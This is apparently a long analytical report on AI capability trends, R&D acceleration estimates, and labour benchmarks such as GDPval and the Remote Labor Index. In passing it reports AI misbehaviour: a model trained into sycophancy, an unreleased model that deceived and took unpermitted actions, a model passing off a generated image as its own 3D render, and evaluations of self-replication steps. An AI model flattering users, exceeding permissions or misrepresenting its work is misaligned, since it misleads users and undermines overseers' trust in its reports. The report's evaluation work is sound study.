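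According to OpenAI's account in early May, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The company's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. The company trusted the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

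The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because people often like being flattered. More participants would only have made the misleading result more precise. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let behavior problems block a release, even when the evidence was testers' impressions rather than a score.

In September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, The Wall Street Journal reported. The decision followed internal tests of deception and of whether the model took only actions it had permission to take, which it did not do reliably. Measuring this kind of conduct takes more than one number, because an agent that asked for permission at every step would stay within its permissions but get very little done.

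Without comparable scores for GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether the newer model behaved worse or OpenAI had made its tests stricter. If developers withhold the models that behave worst, conduct will also seem to improve across public releases, even if training produces as many badly behaved models as before. Users do get better models that way, but the trend reflects which models developers choose to release more than how well they can train them.

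## From a past trend to a forecast

People often use capability records to predict when AI will be able to do a month's work on its own. Such a prediction depends on three separate claims: that scores have risen, that the rate of progress has changed or stayed the same, and that the rise will continue.

An evaluator can show that scores have risen with comparable scores from two dates, if the gap is too large to be luck. Showing that the rate has changed requires scores from at least three dates, and in practice many more. It also requires choosing a scale. If time horizons go from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 at equal intervals, the rate of progress rises when measured in hours but stays constant when measured in doublings. A forecaster who claims that the rise will continue also needs a reason to expect its causes to last, which past scores alone can't provide.

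### How much the date depends on the rate

If a time horizon doubles every D days, the time it takes to grow from h₀ to h₁ is

D × log₂(h₁/h₀)

METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 was at least 16 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Basis | Days to 167 hours | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
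| 89 days | Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | about 300 | February 2027 |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | about 370 | May 2027 |
| 4 months | a round figure for comparison | about 410 | June 2027 |
| 196 days | Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019 | about 665 | February 2028 |

The earliest and latest dates are a year apart, although both rates come from the same METR data.

The forecast date also depends on the starting horizon. If the model's true horizon in May was 32 hours, models would reach month-long tasks one doubling time sooner. At four months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon, the size ErnestScribbler considered, would move the date by almost five months.

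The required success rate affects the forecast date even more. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, so an 80% horizon of 167 hours is 5.4 doublings away. At four months per doubling, that takes about 655 days, eight months longer than reaching the same horizon at 50%. All these dates assume that the trend holds for tasks much longer than those METR had measured well.

### How to detect a change of slope

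A common way to look for a change in the rate is to fit a line that may bend once:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time and τ is the date of the bend. The score rises at rate b before that date and at b + c after it, so c measures the acceleration. Analysts rarely know τ in advance, so they try many dates and keep the one that fits best. This makes a false alarm more likely, because noisy data around a straight line nearly always bends a little somewhere. To account for this, an analyst can run the same search on simulated data with no bend and see how often it finds a bend as large as the one in the real data.

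Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But in the values given earlier, much of the gain came in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, one of the first reasoning models, when the best score rose by 12.7 points. It then took a year to rise by another 12.4 points, to GPT-5.2 Pro.

A one-off jump and a lasting change of rate can look the same for a while. Suppose a score has been rising by 10 points a year. It could jump by 10 points and then continue at the old rate, or its rate could double to 20 points a year. After a year, the score is 20 points higher in both cases. After three years, it is 40 points higher with the jump and 60 points higher with the doubled rate. Telling them apart early requires looking at the models released in between.

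### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed study of an acceleration so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and internal analyses. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. These details come from long quotations in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

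METR calls three of the unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively. METR placed them on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025. Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast* reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and that nearly every version still gave a factor of about two.

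The confidence interval covers only the comparison of slopes on this one index. METR's broader judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Its staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

METR gives reasons the figure could be too high or too low. The AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But growing automation of research could speed up progress further.

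### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading of the estimate is that without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other causes contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

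METR considered several rival explanations for the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Compute was still growing, but steady growth had also contributed to the earlier pace, so it can't by itself explain a faster one. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

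At least one Anthropic researcher seems to disagree. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that this researcher's preferred explanation appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring, and one of them calls it the biggest factor.

The public evidence for AI's role is mostly indirect. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

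Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the individual gain would have to be much larger than the company's. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. For total progress to double to four units while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. Better algorithms require labour and experiments. If these matter equally, and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate takes about 3² = 9 times as much labour.

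Cotra's range is a factor of 4 to 9, which she raises to roughly 10 because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. That is close to the 12 in the staff polls. But the calculation assumes that extra labour caused the doubling, so the match shows that METR's explanation is consistent but doesn't prove it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this project or see the redacted evidence.

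### A jump, a late start or a lasting change

Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in scores. If the jump is counted separately, the remaining scores show progress at only about 1.4 times the old pace, so a year brings about 17 months of progress instead of two years' worth.

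When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it. Starting the new trend ten weeks later raised the ratio to 1.69. These are quick refits of a chart with few models, but they suggest that the size of the acceleration depends on the size of the jump, though some acceleration remains in every refit.

METR's finding about compute doesn't fully settle whether the faster pace will last. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that Mythos used more compute than Anthropic's usual trend would predict, in which case the pace might not last. METR's statement rules out faster growth in compute as the cause, but dprkay points out that it may refer only to the change in slope, so a single unusually large run could still explain part of the jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Rodriguez cites, replies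 to Ord that METR did not rely mainly on these scores, which were just the main part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

Someone who saw only the public releases could reasonably conclude that there was a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in rate, as thezvi concedes. The unreleased models make this harder to believe because they continued along the steeper line. They come at the end of the record, where a few points can change a fitted slope considerably. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR attributes its higher figure of 1.9 to the newer models.

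A public record can also give the wrong rate of progress if the delay between the end of training and release changes. A constant delay only shifts the trend line later. But if the delay grows from one month to four over a year, the public needs 15 months to see 12 months of progress, so the measured rate falls by a fifth. At Anthropic, public models seem to have been only slightly behind internal ones at times. Two of the internal models on METR's chart have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which dprkay converts to about three weeks of progress.

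*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, commenting on METR's report, uses public data to raise a different objection, about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. It argues that the ordinary ECI also shows Anthropic speeding up in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but Anthropic's had not. Training models to reason may have had the same effect at Anthropic a year later, in which case each company sped up once and Anthropic caught up.

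This is a serious problem for anyone who infers AI's role from the change in slope alone. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, popst, adds that the general acceleration in the ECI began at least 18 months before coding models could have sped up researchers much. So a doubling of similar size had already happened without much help from coding models.

The best public scores from all developers also fit nostalgebraist's account. They rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or 15 points a year. That is no faster than the pace after April 2024, so by June the industry had not visibly sped up again. Those figures exclude the later internal models, though, and they can't show what caused Anthropic's acceleration. If AI assistance is the main cause, other developers with equally good coding agents should speed up too, so their next few releases would be a useful test of that explanation.

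### Anthropic's own estimates and the redactions

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. The private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

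Anthropic's policy places the threshold for dramatic acceleration at 2, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

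In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. This is consistent with METR's 1.9, but someone who plans for 1.5 will be late if the factor is 1.9. By early November, Anthropic had written in a filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra quotes it. Rodriguez reports that the company said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold.

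Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but while critics can still refit the index scores, as Ord and dprkay did, they can't examine the reasoning behind the 80% or the details behind METR's view of possible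 bottlenecks.

### Whether the faster pace can last

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the following 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding changed several times as it received more information.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Better AI would speed up research, which would produce still better AI. But faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI would have to provide more and more help just to keep the pace constant, and that help would have to grow even faster for progress to accelerate.

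Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three steps: better AI has to add a lot of research labour, the labour has to increase total research effort, and the effort has to produce better AI. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI now adds a lot of labour. They also count against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop extra labour from helping at all. But the shortage could still matter later, and he concludes that continued acceleration "could go either way."

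Progress may also slow for a reason that doesn't depend on this loop. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post on METR's previous test suite, attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, which developers had begun to scale up from a low level. If a developer raises reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 2% to 50%, the compute used for it grows 25-fold even if total compute stays the same, but after that the share can at most double. The post therefore forecast slower progress from 2026 or 2027. popst makes a similar argument about methods that start cheap and become expensive to scale.

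### The case for a plateau

A more direct challenge to the exponential trend comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They took METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-curve:

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. Growth in hours is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling, and slows after that. METR had said that such a curve would put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

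A ceiling is hard to rule out while the curve is still far below it. When an S-curve of this kind has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early part is only about 11% higher, a gap much smaller than METR's margins of error. At the inflection point, the exponential is twice as high, so the difference becomes visible only when the slowdown is well under way.

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for a plateau. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and its reasoning ability, each of which follows its own S-curve. As base ability levels off, gains in reasoning keep the horizon growing. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. They prove that a product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time and still level off after the last curve does. By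 this explanation, exponential growth continues only if someone keeps finding new sources of improvement.

The simple S-curve fits the 15 horizons much better than METR's line does, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18, but this is weak evidence for the S-curve. It has three adjustable numbers, one more than METR's line. Ge and colleagues also fitted and scored their curve in minutes, while METR fitted the logarithms. In minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5 counts far more than a tenfold miss on an old model with a horizon of a few seconds. Most importantly, Ge and colleagues judged each curve on the same models they had used to fit it, as they acknowledge. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and don't claim to forecast it.

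Later models provide the missing test, at least roughly. The curve's ceiling is twice the horizon at its inflection point, and GPT-5 came out two months after that point. If the curve passes near GPT-5, the ceiling must be less than twice GPT-5's horizon, or about 7 hours even with the 214 minutes from METR's newer suite. METR has since estimated horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos Preview. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain that it could fit under the ceiling, but the one for Mythos Preview is almost certainly above it.

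The simple S-curve was therefore wrong about when progress would level off. The two-component version is harder to reject, because it allowed for rapid improvement in reasoning until mid-2026, and a slowdown would take time to show. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of a slowdown, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

### How earlier forecasts have done

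METR's original trend was wrong in the opposite direction. It correctly predicted that horizons would grow, but they grew much faster than it predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the newer suite. Doubling every seven months would have put the best model a year later at about 3.3 hours. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and the lower end of its interval was 5 hours.

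The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted has not appeared either. The post estimated growth at about tenfold a year, and METR's November estimate is about the same. The post's prediction extends into 2027, so it could still be right.

People with detailed knowledge of the field have also underestimated progress. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong. If Ord's 1.4 is right, though, Greenblatt's upper figure was not far off. How wrong he was depends partly on the unresolved question of the jump.

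Forecasts of more distant events are much harder to score because most of them can't be checked yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, notes that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge forecasters' calibration. It can show how much their forecasts change. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in a single year, to 2047. The median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

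Those revisions suggest that progress surprised the respondents, but don't show that the new dates are accurate. The two medians are still 69 years apart, although the questions sound similar. Sarma and colleagues mention that wording alone can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

People can disagree about whether events are ahead of a forecast even when the forecast is detailed. AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, has the pace of research doubling early that year. Rodriguez concludes from METR's report that the world may be a few months ahead of the scenario. But Naam, who estimated what models complete inside OpenAI, finds that progress has been far slower than the scenario implied. Both could be right, since progress can be faster than forecast on tasks with a clear answer and slower on messy work.

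## What release tracking is used for beyond screening

A record of scores can be useful even if nobody knows how long the trend will last. Barnett and Thiergart describe three uses of evaluations that don't directly prevent a catastrophe. Evaluations can support the basic science of AI by showing how a model's design, size, training data and algorithms affect what it does. They can help society prepare, for instance by giving early warning of jobs that AI is likely to automate. They can also give people who disagree about regulation a shared set of facts.

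### Separating larger training runs from better methods

Training compute and methods usually improve together, so comparing one release with the next can't separate their effects. A longer record that includes training compute can, as in this invented example:

| Model | Year | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2023 | 1 unit | 120 |
| Q | 2023 | 10 units | 130 |
| R | 2025 | 1 unit | 130 |
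| S | 2025 | 10 units | 140 |

P and Q come from the same year, so if their methods are equally good, ten times the compute adds 10 points. R matches Q with a tenth of the compute, so two years of better methods have the same effect as ten times the compute, or about 3.2 times the compute per year. Compute and better methods each account for 10 of the 20 points between P and S.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance. It uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well a model predicts text. The compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with an interval from 1.8 to 5.3. The data end before the first reasoning models, so the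 current rate may be different.

This matters for laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties. If that threshold stayed the same for three years, then at the central estimate, a model trained just below it at the end would perform as well as one trained with 23 times as much compute at the start. At the ends of the interval, the factor is 6 or nearly 150. The European Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms improve, and the record is a good reason to do so, but it shows only roughly how large the change should be.

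Compute also doesn't reflect what developers do after the main training run. The AI Security Institute gave open models of different sizes the same later training and measured how far they shifted people's political views in conversation. The larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. Some small models with this training were about as persuasive as much larger ones, so a rule based on size alone would miss them.

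The harness also affects how many tokens a model needs. With the same model, the institute's best harness for hacking tasks reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

### How GDPval compares models with professionals

The tests most relevant to AI's effect on jobs are made of paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI built, starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within these sectors, OpenAI chose the mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

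Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, with outputs such as slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For the published scores, experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a professional on 220 of the tasks. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because Grok's outputs sometimes included its name.

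The win rate is how often the graders preferred the model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model once, checking the result and redoing the task if it wasn't good enough:

| Model | Win rate | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times |
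| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times |

A professional needs 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to check the model's version. With GPT-5, the professional spends 109 minutes checking every time, and another 404 minutes redoing the task in the 61% of cases where the model loses. Including the few minutes the model needs, the average is about 360 minutes per task. GPT-5 produces its answer 90 times as fast as a person, but checking and redoing the work reduce the time saved to 11%.

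The break-even win rate is about 28%. Having staff try GPT-4o first would have wasted their time, while the same policy with GPT-5 would have saved some. A record of successive releases can therefore change a firm's decision about whether to adopt the policy, and a firm can repeat the calculation with its own checking times.

The estimate is too pessimistic in that many of GPT-5's losing answers were usable, just not as good as the professional's. But it also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, which makes it too optimistic. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers, or 1.8% of all its answers, as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. GPT-5 saves about $54 per task, so if reviewers catch nine in ten of these mistakes, the saving disappears once each missed one costs about $30,000, which it easily could in medicine or law.

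Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, with work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure counts ties, so it isn't directly comparable with the table. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, also counting ties, when it launched the model in December 2025.

### How the Remote Labor Index scores whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a much less impressive picture of the same period. It collects 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours.

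An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%, or six projects.

The later results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, except those for the last three models. Those come from *The Looming Labor Cliff* by the industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026), who takes them from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

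| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The rise is far too large to be luck, but better models explain only part of it. From GPT-5.5 onwards, the Center for AI Safety used a stronger harness, in which agents could operate more than 30 professional programs and work for up to 24 hours, while a second agent criticised each draft. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Opus 4.6's score comes from an older set-up, so the step from 4.2% to 8.3% reflects both a better model and better tools.

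The newest scores need similar care. The rate rose by a factor of 2.6 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 and from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. Both increases could reflect real progress or an improvement to a harness that both newer models used.

Fable 5's results also illustrate how to handle missing data by calculating the lowest possible score. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported an earlier score of 16.1% on 218 projects. Another 22 were missing because the US government restricted access to the model before the test was finished. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8.

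Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which it calibrated to agree with people on four older models. The AI judge then scored Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from human judges, and GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the substitution, and the AI judge couldn't reliably operate the software. It ranked them in roughly the right order, but anyone who relied on its scores would have greatly overestimated the models' progress.

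The human scores are also somewhat uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed more than 94% of the time, but two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Agreement will be a more meaningful check now that the best models pass 41%.

### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. The two benchmarks differ mainly in the kind of work they test. The standard of success can't explain the gap, since both figures count work that is at least as good as a professional's.

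Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Language models are relatively good at these. The Remote Labor Index has far more design, video, audio and 3D work, which requires specialised software and visual judgement. It also leaves out back-end programming, because the judges' web-based platform couldn't easily show the results. GDPval therefore leans towards work that suits language models and the Remote Labor Index towards work that doesn't, so neither percentage is an estimate of how much of the economy AI can automate.

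On GDPval, models do best on tasks of under two hours and worse on longer ones, but on the Remote Labor Index, the success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. An agent that finishes hours of coding work in minutes can fail to transcribe a short piece of music. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided against calculating a time horizon from the index's results.

Both tests leave out much of what makes a job difficult. They give the model a complete brief, and it never has to ask a client what they meant or negotiate with a colleague. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

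### From a score to a warning about jobs

A rising automation rate suggests that some freelancers will face more competition, but it doesn't show how many will lose work or when. That depends first on how much of a job the tested tasks make up. If tasks like those in GDPval fill half of a 40-hour week, GPT-5's 11% saving frees about two hours. An employer could use that time to cut staff slightly, take on more clients or improve the work.

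Whether machines can compete with people for work depends as much on cost as on ability. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks, and if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Software is much cheaper to deploy than robots, so the delay should be shorter for office work, but in both cases anyone relying on ability scores alone would have expected competition too soon.

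Employers also have standards that a general test may not capture. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, which can still leave someone with a lot of work to do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

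A useful warning would therefore have to name an occupation and a date. It would combine the share of working hours that models can handle, the full cost of using them, including checking their work, and the number of employers that use them. Forecasters would have to publish the warning, then compare it with later employment and pay. After a few rounds, a training agency would know whether a jump from 16% to 41% on the Remote Labor Index usually comes before a fall in design work, and how long it has to respond. Without that comparison, the scores justify watching an occupation closely, but not telling people to leave it.

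### A government's record of capabilities

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the clearest example of a record meant as a common reference for policy. The institute has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, some before release. The report covers models up to October 2025.

| Type of task | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks for an apprentice | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
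| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |

In 2025, the institute also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level cybersecurity tasks, which usually require at least ten years of experience. Models still did badly on the later stages of a realistic attack on a computer network. They were much better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves to a new machine and staying there.

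Progress in biology was just as fast. Experts with doctorates scored 38% on the institute's open-ended biology questions, and the best models now score roughly 61%. The institute also asked people without scientific training to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who used only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% succeeded with the internet alone, about 54% would succeed with a model. This comparison is more useful to a minister than a quiz score because it measures what AI adds to what people could already do.

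The charts have weaknesses as a record of releases. The institute doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't compare its results with their own. Many charts show only the best result so far, which hides releases that scored lower than earlier ones. For some models from before 2025, the institute tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. It acknowledges that this makes the early scores too high and progress look slower than it was.

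None of this casts much doubt on a rise from 9% to 50%. A government that sees such a rise has good reason to secure hospitals and power companies sooner than planned, instead of waiting until models can reliably do expert-level tasks.

### How far open and Chinese models trail

Governments also want to know how soon an ability will spread from the leading companies to everyone else. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can download them and cheaply remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. The usual measure of this spread is the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model that matches its score.

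The AI Security Institute calculated two such lags, about four months using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and up to eight months using METR's time horizons. The institute suggests the estimates may differ because developers of open models tune them more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or because open models are weaker at long tasks. If the first explanation is right, the longer lag better reflects the gap in real ability.

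Epoch AI has used the ECI for the same purpose. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag of open-weight models at about 3 months. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The two comparisons overlap only partly, since some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported their gap with American models in ability rather than time. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. This result helps someone choosing a model today, but it doesn't show how long the advantage will last.

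An average lag can look too short if it leaves out models that have not been matched yet. Suppose open models matched two closed models after four and six months, while a third closed model is still unmatched after nine. The two completed gaps average five months, but all three will average more than six.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can suddenly find a new kind of software flaw, an eight-month lag gives companies twice as long to fix their systems as a four-month one. But the lag in hacking ability may differ from the lag in general ability, so a government that wants to rely on it should measure it on hacking tasks. The lag between leading companies and everyone else is also some evidence about the concentration of power, which Barnett and Thiergart list among the effects that evaluations could reveal early.

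### Objections to keeping score

Publishing scores can change what developers work on. Hong and colleagues compare some models to students taught to pass one particular exam. A popular ranking could also lead developers to work less on abilities that nobody measures.

How harmful it is for developers to work towards a higher score depends on the test. A developer who improves at the Remote Labor Index by making agents check their drawings has probably also made them more useful to architects. The index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, so developers can't simply train on the answers. But developers work towards what a test measures, even when the test is good, and a test of how much paid work AI can replace encourages them to replace it. Also scoring how well people work with AI would encourage developers to improve that too.

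A more serious worry is that tests of dangerous abilities could help developers improve those abilities. Patwardhan and colleagues improved a model this way using a harmless test, GDPval. They noticed that GPT-5 often lost because of bad formatting, so they told it to inspect its files before submitting them, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The same process would work on a test of hacking or virus design.

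The AI Security Institute publishes overall results but withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. This is sensible, because policymakers need to know the trend but not the test questions. Some risk remains, since a developer can see from the scores alone which abilities are weak and try to improve them. But a developer determined to do so can write its own tests, so governments would probably lose more than developers if the results were also kept secret.

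A few organisations produce most of the evidence. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, for example, takes its results from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, so a score that appears both there and in the original source is a single measurement. OpenAI built GDPval and sells some of the models that GDPval tests. A competitor's model came first in OpenAI's study, which is reassuring, but outsiders still have to trust how OpenAI chose the occupations and tasks.

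The expert time required is a large part of the reason. GDPval's published scores use nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 in all, and each takes an expert more than an hour, which adds up to about a year of full-time work per model. A second organisation could do a useful check without repeating all of this work. If its own experts regraded 100 of the same outputs, it could find out whether the original graders were too generous, but it would need separate tasks to check whether the test covers the right work.

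## Whether an improving record shows that future models will be safe

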